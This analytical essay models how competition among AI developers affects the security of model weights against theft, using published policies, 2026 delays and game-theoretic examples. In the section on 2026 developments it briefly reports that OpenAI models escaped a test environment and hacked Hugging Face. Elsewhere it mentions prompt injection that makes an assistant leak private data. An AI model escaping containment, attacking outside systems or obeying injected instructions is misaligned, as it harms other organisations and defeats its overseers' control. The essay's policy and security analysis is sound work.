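By 2025, the leading developers had published policies that called for stronger security for models with more dangerous capabilities. AI Lab Watch compared three of these policies with RAND's scale of security levels (SLs). Google DeepMind recommended levels from about SL2 to about SL4, with SL4 for models that can do AI research with almost no human involvement. OpenAI required a "High" standard and left its stricter "Critical" standard for later. AI Lab Watch found the "High" standard too vague to check and judged it to be around SL2 or slightly better.

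Anthropic's standard at the time, ASL-3, was meant to stop most attackers, but it didn't cover state programmes that specifically target the company, as well as about ten other groups with comparable means. It also didn't cover insiders who can request access to systems that handle the weights. AI Lab Watch says Anthropic added the exception for insiders at the last minute, and suspects the company couldn't otherwise have met its standard. A later standard, ASL-4, would cover theft by states, but Anthropic hadn't yet specified what it would involve.

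All three policies allowed for lower safeguards if competitors were less careful:

- OpenAI could reduce its requirements if it confirmed that a rival had released a dangerous system without comparable protection. It would have to say so publicly, stay more protective than the rival and conclude that the change didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk.
- Google DeepMind said its adoption of the measures might depend on whether other organisations adopted similar ones.
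- Anthropic might lower its safeguards if a rival passed a dangerous threshold without them, since its own contribution to the risk would then be small. It would also press the US government to act.

These clauses look like the responses in a race model, where a developer does best to reduce its security when its rivals have little. But a developer in the small security model cuts security to keep up, whereas Anthropic's stated reason is that extra care achieves little when someone else is careless. For theft, this reasoning holds only if the rival's unprotected model is about as useful to a thief as Anthropic's own.

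Developers have also changed their commitments. In 2023, Anthropic promised to define ASL-4 by the time it built a model that needed ASL-3. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reports that when Anthropic released such a model, Claude Opus 4, in May 2025, its policy included capability thresholds for ASL-4 but not the detailed warning-sign tests the company had also promised. Anthropic replied that the 2023 policy was outdated and that an October 2024 revision had changed how the levels worked.

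In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote the whole policy. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that the company had dropped its pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate, and would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors. Anthropic now lists preventing the theft of its models as a goal in a public roadmap. A goal is easier to miss than a condition that a company must meet before it trains a model. The new position on pausing closely resembles that of the leader in the 2013 model, which takes only as much precaution as its lead allows.

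These policies set out a company's intentions, and outsiders can rarely check whether it has met them. In February 2024, Ladish guessed that most developers were between SL2 and SL3. In a later talk, *Security*, Thiergart estimated that most were finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3, with a few perhaps starting on SL4. Both were informed guesses, and neither suggests that any developer could keep out a major state that made the theft a priority.

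### What developers did in 2026

Several companies slowed some of their work in 2026 for reasons connected with security. Only some of these cases concern theft.

| When | What the developer slowed | Main purpose |
|---|---|---|
| April to early summer | Anthropic paused most new product features and moved engineers to security | Theft and attacks involving AI agents, as well as reliability and privacy |
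| July and August | Anthropic paused external cyber evaluations and higher-risk training exercises | Containment |
| August | OpenAI paused work that didn't meet its new security requirements | Mostly containment |
| Autumn | Anthropic delayed pre-training of its next model | Theft and alignment |

The April effort began before the summer's incidents. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that the company's exposure was growing faster than its defences. Its Mythos model had become a target for well-resourced attackers, and its staff were using so many AI agents that the usual ways of controlling access no longer worked. Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and each team had to meet strict criteria before returning to its old work. Among other changes, it reduced the number of accounts with permanent access to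 systems holding model weights and blocked outgoing traffic from its computing clusters by default.

Anthropic had about 5,300 employees at the end of September, according to Zvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, so 150 engineers would be just under 3% of them. If each engineer cost $1 million a year, an invented but generous figure, six months of their work would cost $75 million. The Indian Express' *What Anthropic's IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026) reports computing and infrastructure expenses of $8.95 billion for the first half of 2026, more than a hundred times as much. The main drawback of the move was probably the features these engineers didn't build.

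Most of that slowdown affected customers rather than research. Some researchers left pre-training and reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) for a while, but the large group came from product teams. The autumn effort took more staff away from work that matters to the race. Anthropic moved dozens of technical staff, mainly from its reinforcement learning, pre-training and inference teams, followed by more than 100 others. A developer trying to protect its speed would move product engineers first, so the order fits a race model, but it would also fit a company that found a bigger problem than it had expected.

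In its share prospectus of 26 October, Anthropic said it had postponed the pre-training of a new model by more than a month to strengthen its protection against theft, as described in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic IPO filing reveals month-long AI training pause and security failures* (2026). It also told investors that such pauses could postpone revenue and leave it behind its competitors. The delay from November to January, which Amodei announced on 30 November, may be the same one, an extension of it, or a separate one.

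In August, OpenAI paused the internal work on its Astra model that didn't meet strengthened controls. Hindustan Times reports that it had also paused some training after its models hacked another AI company, Hugging Face. Both decisions followed an escape from a test environment, so they are better evidence of how OpenAI handles containment than of how it protects against theft. The stricter controls may also have made the weights harder to steal.

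### How well the models fit

The models may still be consistent with Anthropic becoming more careful in a year when competition was fierce and the prize was growing. In the small security model, the size of the prize doesn't affect the security level developers choose if theft destroys a fixed share of the prize, and other quantities probably changed. For example, if λ and k are both 0.8 and half of all winners attract a capable thief, three developers choose a security level of 0.15. If every winner attracts one, they choose 0.65. Anthropic described a change of this kind when it said that Mythos had become valuable enough for serious attackers to want.

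k may have fallen too. By the end of November, Anthropic had found and fixed more than 18,000 security flaws in its internal systems, and Claude was helping to write replacements for outside software the company depended on. AI Lab Watch expects AI to speed up some kinds of security work considerably, and suggests that developers should concentrate for now on the parts that AI can't speed up. If k is falling, a developer also has a reason to put off expensive work until it gets cheaper. Attackers can use the same tools, however, so 18,000 repairs don't tell us whether the weights have become safer.

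A race in which the highest score always wins fits the record less well, because it would leave almost no room for voluntary delay between equal competitors with a modest private loss. The versions with some luck, or with a leader using up part of its lead, allow for a six-week delay. Zvi thought that Anthropic had the best model available that autumn, which would support the explanation that it used up part of its lead. He also took the prospectus to mean that the company wouldn't slow the frontier on its own. The delay is compatible with that, because a company can spend a few weeks on its own protection without trying to slow everyone else.

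Amodei's request for legislation also fits the models. He argues that voluntary commitments aren't enough because one careless company could endanger the public, and he wants regulators to be able to block training when the risks are unacceptable. In the small model, even developers who care only about themselves gain from a common rule. The request would also make sense for a company that expects to meet the rule more easily than its competitors.

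### Why rivalry can speed up software fixes

Research on ordinary software challenges the race models. Arora and co-authors studied how quickly software companies release patches, which are repairs for security flaws, and some of their work found that rivalry speeds up fixes. If competition always reduced security, rivalry should have slowed them down.

Patching differs from protecting weights because a company patches a product it has already sold, so it doesn't have to hold back the release that wins the market. Customers can also often see whether a patch has arrived and compare it with a competitor's. If two products share a flaw, one company's patch draws attention to the other's delay. In the small model, this is like a negative k, because being more secure would improve a company's chance of winning. More competitors would then give that company more customers to gain.

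As with patches, engineers could make many of the 18,000 repairs at Anthropic without stopping the researchers. But customers can't see these repairs, or tell whether 500 people or 50 have access to the weights. AI Lab Watch notes that a developer can't simply demonstrate its security level, even if it wants to. Rivalry might therefore do little harm to routine repairs but much more to restrictions on access, so the number of fixed flaws would be a poor measure of how the race affects weight security.

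### Racing, misjudged risk or a shortage of staff?

Developers may have too little security for reasons unrelated to racing. Governments and their contractors have failed to protect secrets they badly wanted to keep, even when they weren't cutting security to beat a competitor to market. Ladish describes how Chinese hackers stole plans for the F-35 fighter by getting into less secure contractors, and took 22 million personnel records from the US government.

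One alternative is that managers underestimate the danger. In the earlier Gordon and Loeb example, a company whose first dollar of security saves $2.72 should remove 63% of its expected loss. If it believes attacks are half as likely as they really are, it removes only 26%. The mistake is easy to make because, as Ladish points out, most names on leaked US National Security Agency target lists never appeared in public reports of hacking.

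Misjudging the threat also makes a race worse. With three developers, k = 0.4 and λ = 0.5, all choose full security. If they believe only half of all winners attract a thief, they choose a security level of 0.30. Ignorance isn't a complete explanation, though, because Anthropic at least knows which attackers it faces. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* (2026) describes the company's warnings to investors about states, insiders and spies who apply for jobs under false identities. Anthropic may still misjudge how likely these attackers are to succeed.

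A lack of skilled people may limit security more than a lack of money. In 2022, Anthropic's security team was Ladish and one colleague, both part-time. By early 2024 it had a few dozen people and planned to double again. At the end of June 2026 the company held about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments, according to Zvi, yet it still had to borrow engineers from its product and research teams. That suggests it was short of people who knew its systems and could start at once. Even with ample money, a company can't quickly hire such people or get a secure building finished.

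The three explanations predict different behaviour, so better data could separate them:

- A racing developer buys protection that costs only money and skips protection that slows its researchers. If a binding rule slows every competitor equally, it adds the slower kind too.
- A developer that misjudges the risk neglects both kinds. A secret government briefing or a successful test attack should make it improve quickly, even though its rivals haven't changed.
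- A developer short of staff wants both kinds but leaves security jobs unfilled and projects unfinished. A rule wouldn't help much until it had trained or hired more people.

Anthropic showed signs of the first and the third in 2026. It accepted some delay, asked for a rule that would bind everyone, and moved staff it couldn't immediately replace. The second is harder to judge. Amodei said no incident or credible suspicion of one had prompted the training delay, but a company can also revise its view of the risk after studying its own weaknesses.

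To test these explanations properly, researchers would need the same figures from several developers: security spending, vacancies, the number of people who can reach the weights, the weeks lost to each measure, and the results of independent test attacks. Developers publish very little of this. The Indian Express' *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks* reports that Anthropic didn't disclose in its draft prospectus how much it spent on safety research. Anthropic said separately that safety took 6% of the computing power for its AI research in a sample week in July, but that figure covers safety rather than security. Most of the evidence on theft also comes from Anthropic, and companies that don't announce their delays may behave differently.

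## What do the models leave out?

Leaving out the thief's choices changes the results more than any other omission. In the small security model, the chance of theft depends only on how much security a developer buys, but a real state can study a developer's defences before choosing its targets and how hard to try.

### When the thief responds

In a Stackelberg game, one player commits to a choice and the other sees it before responding. Majumdar and Chavan (2026), in *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security*, use such a game to work out when defences make an attack not worth attempting. The defender searches its system for a flaw and hopes to fix it before the attacker finds it. The outcome depends on these quantities:

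- m is the rate at which the defender finds and fixes flaws.
- ρ is the rate at which it repairs the system after a break-in, so a break-in lasts 1/ρ on average.
- a is the attacker's effort, which costs c per unit and finds flaws at the rate ra.
- v is what the attacker gains per unit of time while a break-in lasts.

The attacker finds the flaw first with probability ra/(ra + m), so its expected payoff is

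(v/ρ) × ra/(ra + m) − ca.

The first bit of effort brings a gain of vr/(mρ) per unit, and further effort brings less. The attacker therefore stays away if even the first bit isn't worth its cost, which means

mρ ≥ vr/c.

In Majumdar and Chavan's illustrative numbers, m, ρ, r and c are all 1 and v is 4. The attacker then breaks in 50% of the time. The defender could deter it by doubling the rates m and ρ, which would raise their product from 1 to the required 4. But if a state gains 100 times as much from a break-in as a gang does, the defender needs both rates to be ten times as high to deter the state as to deter the gang.

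If the attacker isn't deterred, its response can help or hurt the defender. The table uses their formulas to show what happens when the defender raises m from 1 to 2.

| Attacker's gain v | Chance of a break-in before | After, if the attacker's effort stays the same | After, if the attacker responds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 50% | 33% | 29% |
| 16 | 75% | 60% | 65% |

The attacker partly gives up when v is 4, but tries harder to stay ahead of the defender when v is 16. In this model, an attacker responds to slightly more security by trying harder whenever its chance of success is better than even. Models with a fixed chance of theft therefore understate how much security helps when defences are already good, and overstate it when a developer with poor defences faces a determined state.

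Deterring an attacker can also cost the defender more than accepting some risk. Suppose a break-in costs the defender 8 per unit of time, raising m by one costs 1.5 and raising ρ by one costs 2. A defender that adds nothing expects to lose 4, and deterring the attacker would cost about 3.4. The cheapest choice is to spend 1.4 and accept a one-in-three chance of a break-in, for a total expected cost of 3.0. Deterrence would become the cheapest choice if the break-in also cost other people at least 4 per unit of time and the defender counted that harm as its own.

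Majumdar and Chavan consider attacks on AI systems in use, such as hidden instructions that trick an assistant into disclosing private data. Their attacker stops gaining once the defender repairs the system, whereas a thief who has copied a model's weights keeps them. Quick repair therefore protects weights only if it interrupts the copying. If the weights fill two terabytes and the network limits outgoing data to 50 gigabytes a day, copying them takes 40 days, which gives the developer time to notice. Once the thief has the whole file, they benefit from it until the model is out of date. If a developer slows down to improve security, each stolen model may therefore stay useful for longer.

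### When attackers learn to beat the defences

*The Adversarial Discount* allows attackers to respond in a second way. An attacker that invests in AI gets stronger attacks, but it also learns to defeat the particular defences it faces, for instance by evading a detection system or flooding it with false alarms. In a simple case of the model, the chance of a break-in is

h/(h + 1 + δd),

where h is the strength of the attack, d is the defender's investment and δ is how much each unit of that investment achieves.

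Suppose h and δ are both 1 and the defender invests 2. The chance of a break-in is 25%. If the attacker raises h to 1.5, the chance rises to 33%, and if it also learns enough to halve δ, the chance rises to 43%. The defender would have to double its investment to get back to 33%. The attacker gains more by learning to beat the defences when the defender has invested more in them, so the defender's spending encourages the attacker to adapt.

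Like other models in which the thief responds, this one implies that a defender should spend more money than Gordon and Loeb suggest. If protection slows development instead of requiring money, a developer has to slow down more for the same reduction in risk. This has much the same effect as a higher k, which lowers security in the small model.

Strong defences may also lead a state to change its methods rather than give up. *The Adversarial Discount* argues that an attacker with a lot to gain will drop complex attacks, which leave traces in many systems, and try simpler ones. These are less powerful, so the defences still do some good even if the state keeps attacking.

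A thief may switch to a less secure developer, which pushes security up. If two developers have equally valuable weights and a thief can make only one attempt, the thief will target the less secure one. Each developer has a reason to stay slightly more secure than the other, much as they compete on speed. The public gains little if the thief only switches targets. *The Adversarial Discount* suggests that companies may therefore spend too much on private defences, though it argues this informally and doesn't derive it from the model.

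### When partial security achieves nothing

The small model also assumes that every increase in security makes theft less likely. But against a state's top-priority operation, a developer might get almost no protection until its defences are nearly complete, because the attackers have the time and skill to find any remaining gap.

Suppose, then, that a developer can choose only full security, at a fifth of its normal speed (k = 0.8), or none, and that λ is again 0.5. Two developers then expect these shares of the prize:

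| | B secures | B doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| **A secures** | A 0.50, B 0.50 | A 0.17, B 0.42 |
| **A doesn't** | A 0.42, B 0.17 | A 0.25, B 0.25 |

There are two equilibria, one where both developers secure their weights and one where neither does. In each, neither developer gains by switching alone. When they could choose any level of security, both chose 0.50 and expected a payoff of 0.38, so removing the middle options can make them better or worse off, depending on which equilibrium they reach.

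With three developers, full security for everyone is no longer an equilibrium. Each would have an expected payoff of 0.33, but one that dropped its security would win five times out of seven and expect 0.36. In the only equilibrium, no developer has any security and each expects 0.17.

More generally, full security for everyone is stable if λ is at least kM, where M is 1 − 1/n as before. At k = 0.8, the cut-off is 0.40 with two developers, 0.53 with three and 0.64 with five. The next table compares the two kinds of security at the same k.

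| Private loss λ | Two developers, any level | Two developers, all or nothing | Three developers, any level | Three developers, all or nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.06 | None | 0 | None |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | All or none | 0.35 | None |
| 0.6 | 0.61 | All or none | 0.48 | All or none |
| 0.8 | 0.75 | All | 0.65 | All |

Thresholds therefore raise security when theft hurts the developer a lot and lower it when theft hurts the developer little. Theft by a state that doesn't compete for customers probably hurts the developer little.

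They also change what it takes for an agreement to hold. When security came in small steps, two developers that had promised full security were each tempted to cut it to 0.71. If a security level of 0.71 is worthless, that temptation disappears. At λ = 0.5, two developers would then keep their promise as long as each trusted the other to do the same, but three would need someone to enforce it.

A small technical advance could also have a large effect. For three developers with λ = 0.5, full security becomes stable once k falls from 0.8 to 0.75. The developers might still stay at no security, because that is also an equilibrium, but an agreement to move to full security together would now hold.

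Real security lies between the two versions, because partial measures still stop less capable thieves. Developers could therefore cluster around SL3, with little reason to go only part of the way to SL5.

### When one developer's leak harms another

Developers share suppliers, hire each other's staff and often know the same techniques, though they don't usually hold copies of each other's weights. A thief can steal a shared secret from whichever holder is easiest to rob, so a developer's own defences protect only part of the secret's value. The Cipher Brief mentions a 2023 intrusion into OpenAI's internal messaging system that exposed design details, and a former Google employee whom prosecutors charged in 2024 with stealing AI trade secrets.

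*Interdependent Security* (Kunreuther and Heal, 2002) studied this problem in airlines. An airline can screen the bags its own passengers check in, but a bomb may arrive in a bag from another airline. The bomb that destroyed Pan Am flight 103 over Lockerbie in 1988 travelled from Malta through Frankfurt and London, and no one inspected it at either transfer.

Suppose each of two airlines has a 20% chance of suffering a disaster from its own bags and a 10% chance of suffering one from the other's. Screening costs 185 and removes only the first danger. A disaster costs 1,000, and a second one adds nothing to the loss. An airline then expects these costs:

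| | The other airline screens | The other airline doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| It screens | 185 | 285 |
| It doesn't | 200 | 280 |

Each airline does best by doing what the other does. If neither screens, each expects to lose 280, compared with 185 if both screen. Screening is worth less to an airline when the other doesn't screen, because a bomb may still arrive from the other airline.

The assumption that a second disaster adds no further harm fits the theft of secrets well, because a competitor that has already learned a technique gains little by stealing it again. It is less realistic to assume that a precaution removes all of a developer's own risk of theft.

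A small penalty can change the outcome. In this example, a fine of just over 5 would persuade an airline to screen even if the other airline didn't, although screening costs 185. An industry association could have the same effect if its members refused to accept bags from airlines that didn't screen. Similarly, AI developers could refuse to use a supplier that didn't meet a common standard.

For shared secrets, Kunreuther and Heal's version for computer networks fits better than the one for airlines. A bomb can explode only once, but an intruder who gets in through one computer can harm all the others. If p is the chance of a loss through one's own system, q is the chance of one through each unprotected system elsewhere, L is the loss and j is the number of other members without protection, then protecting oneself is worth

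pL(1 − q)ʲ.

With the same numbers, protection is worth 200 to a member if every other member has it, 180 if one other member lacks it, 131 if four lack it and 77 if nine lack it. In a large group, a member may gain almost nothing from protection if no other member has it.

The same formula shows how a few developers can change what all of them do. Suppose there are five developers and protection costs 150. If none has it, protection is worth only 131 to a developer that buys it alone, so nobody does. If two developers buy it together, each of the other three faces only two unprotected rivals, so protection is worth 162 to it and all three will buy it. One developer wouldn't be enough, because protection would then be worth only 146 to the others. *Modeling interdependent risks* (Heal and Kunreuther, 2007) calls the smallest group that can start such a change the minimum critical coalition,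 and shows that it is also the cheapest one.

In a race, the first two developers to add security would lose speed until the others followed. A developer could avoid this by offering to add security only if a named rival does the same.

### The weakest link

Members of a group may also value a secret very differently. Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding* compares three ways people's efforts can combine, using a city's defences as an example. The strength of a single wall may depend on everyone's total effort. The lowest stretch matters most if each person builds one stretch, and only the best wall matters if each person builds a separate wall.

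Suppose a developer and its supplier both hold a secret worth 100 to the developer and 20 to the supplier, and each unit of effort costs either of them 10. If each further unit removes the same percentage of the remaining risk, the developer would want a 90% chance of keeping the secret and the supplier a 50% chance. If the secret is only as safe as the less secure party makes it, the chance of keeping it is at most 50%, because the developer would gain nothing by doing more than its supplier. The best level would be 83%, counting both parties' costs and benefits. The developer could get closer to that by paying the supplier to do more.

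When security depends on total effort, the developer would do all the work and the supplier would free-ride. The same happens when only the best effort matters, for instance if one developer designs a secure chip that all of them can use. Shared research on defences may therefore depend on the developer with the most to lose, while the safety of a shared secret is limited by the holder with the least interest in protecting it.

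If security costs differ between parties, adding more of them makes the weakest-link problem worse, because a bigger group is more likely to include one for which security is very expensive. This is another reason more competitors could mean less security, even if none of them changes its speed in response to the others.

Developers could also share warnings. In *The Adversarial Discount*, a defender has a fixed capacity for interpreting signs of an attack and spreads it over all its systems. With ten systems, the attacker's initial advantage is ten times as large when the defender treats each system separately as when warnings from each one fully inform the others. A developer can share warnings among its own systems, but it can recognise a campaign against several companies only if the others tell it what they have seen. Each company gets only part of the benefit of its reports, so all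 of them may share too little.

### Customers and contracts

A developer can also have reasons to spend on security that don't depend on winning. Suppose customers pay a developer a bonus for security whether or not it wins, worth a tenth of the prize for full security and proportionally less for partial security. In the small model with two developers, k = 0.8 and λ = 0.5, this bonus raises security from 0.50 to 0.66.

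Customers will pay such a bonus only if theft would hurt them. Tsoy finds that when companies bear the cost of everyday AI errors, competition generally leads them to invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's profit. A bank that gives a developer confidential data has a similar reason to demand good security. The bank has less reason to care about the weights, because a thief can copy them without touching its data. Customer demand therefore helps protect weights mainly where the same defences also protect customers' data.

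A government that buys AI can use its contracts to raise security. If it offers a contract worth 4% of the prize to any developer with a security level of at least 0.8, both developers choose 0.8, since falling just short would lose them the whole contract. A proportional bonus would have to pay each developer 20% of the prize to get the same result. The minimum standard is much cheaper, but it works only if the government can measure security well enough to refuse a developer that falls short.

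Money earned during the race matters too. Suppose each developer has an existing business worth a fifth of the prize, and a theft would destroy half of it. This raises security to 0.66, as the customers' bonus does. But customers may leave if a developer's new models arrive late. If full security would cost the business sales worth 16% of the prize, the two effects together would lower security to 0.36. Revenue during the race therefore makes developers more careful only if it depends more on trust than on having the newest model.

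### Courts and the state

Liability raises a developer's private loss, but a company can't pay more than it owns. If the prize is all it has, even unlimited liability can't raise λ above 1, where two developers choose a security level of 0.83. Harm beyond the company's value has no further effect on that choice.

Varian finds a second problem when security depends on the weakest link. If the law makes one party pay for all the damage, the other party expects full compensation and stops being careful, so the thief can get in through the careless party's systems. He shows that a negligence rule works better, where the court sets a standard of care and only a party that falls below it has to pay.

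Suppose the small model sets a security standard of 0.8, and a winner that is robbed loses everything if its security was below that level. Both developers then choose 0.8, and each expects 0.45 of the prize, compared with 0.42 under unlimited liability. Security is nearly the same under both rules, but with the standard, a developer that took good care doesn't have to pay if it is robbed anyway.

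Help from the state can raise or lower security, depending on its form. Suppose the state stops 40% of thefts from the winner, whatever the developers do. With λ = 0.5, the developers behave as if λ were 0.3 and cut their own security from 0.50 to 0.06. The chance of theft rises from 50% to 57%, because the developers use the state's protection to go faster. In this example, the state has to stop more than half of all thefts before the winner becomes safer than it was without help. Kunreuther and Heal cite a similar result, that homeowners do less to protect themselves when the public spends more on fire departments.

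If the state instead makes security less of a burden, for example by providing secure buildings or faster staff vetting, developers raise their security. When this help lowers k from 0.8 to 0.6, both developers raise their security to 0.78. The state could also protect only developers that meet a standard, which would work like the contract.

The opinion piece in The Cipher Brief, published before the White House's AI Action Plan, mainly proposes that the government provide information and coordination, through classified briefings about threats, a lead agency for the industry and a centre where developers could exchange warnings. With briefings, a developer learns how likely an attack is but isn't shielded from it, so briefings are less likely than direct protection to make the developer careless, unless it had overestimated the threat.

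### When money can't buy enough security

In the models, a developer can always get more security by giving up speed or money, but Anthropic's need to borrow engineers from other teams suggests that skilled people may be the tighter limit. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists personnel, hardware, software and facilities as things developers would have to invest in, and The Cipher Brief mentions shortages of cybersecurity workers.

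Suppose three developers with k = 0.8 have only enough staff for a security level of 0.40. At λ = 0.6 they would want 0.48 and at λ = 0.8 they would want 0.65, but they reach only 0.40 in both cases. A fine or a bigger private loss would not raise their security until they could find more people. A rule requiring 0.65 would stop them from training new models until they met it.

If the number of qualified engineers is fixed, developers that compete for them mostly drive up salaries. They may also hire engineers away from their suppliers. If the suppliers are already the weakest link, this makes the whole group less secure, even though each developer has a bigger security team.

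More spending can't always make security work faster either. Majumdar and Chavan calculate how long it takes to repair a system by repeated testing. If a system has 1,000 flaws, and each round of tests has at least a 5% chance of finding each remaining flaw, the developer has at least a 95% chance of having fixed them all after 199 rounds. This assumes that every repair works and that later changes don't undo it.

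It also assumes that nobody adds new flaws. If the system keeps growing, the developer may eventually fix each flaw and still always have others open. A developer that keeps adding computing clusters and AI agents to win a race is in this position. Racing may therefore lower security even if the developer doesn't cut its security budget.

AI could relax some of these limits. If it doubled the chance of finding each flaw to 10% per round, 100 rounds would be enough. But attackers can use AI too, and the models disagree about who gains more:

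- *Majumdar and Chavan.* If AI doubles the speed at which both sides find flaws, the chance of a break-in stays the same. If it also doubles the speed of repairs, the chance falls from 50% to 29% in their example.
- *Varian.* In his simple contest, the attacker gives up if the defender's cost of effort, relative to its benefit from success, is lower than the attacker's. Halving both sides' costs doesn't change which side that favours.
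- *The Adversarial Discount.* Attackers can adapt as soon as they find a weakness, while defenders have to make sure that a repair doesn't break anything else. A defender that uses AI to attack its own systems can reduce this disadvantage but not remove it.

The disagreement comes mostly from the models' different assumptions about repairs. AI helps a defender most where it can test and install a fix quickly, as it often can in software, and much less with vetting staff or building an isolated network.

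Developers can influence the balance between attackers and defenders. *The Oracle's Gambit* (2026) analyzes a frontier developer's decision about how to release a model that helps software companies find and repair flaws but also helps attackers exploit them. The developer moves first, and its release policy sets how much access each side gets. A developer that used a new model to repair its own systems before releasing it would have a head start over attackers, but would lose it if a thief copied the unreleased model.
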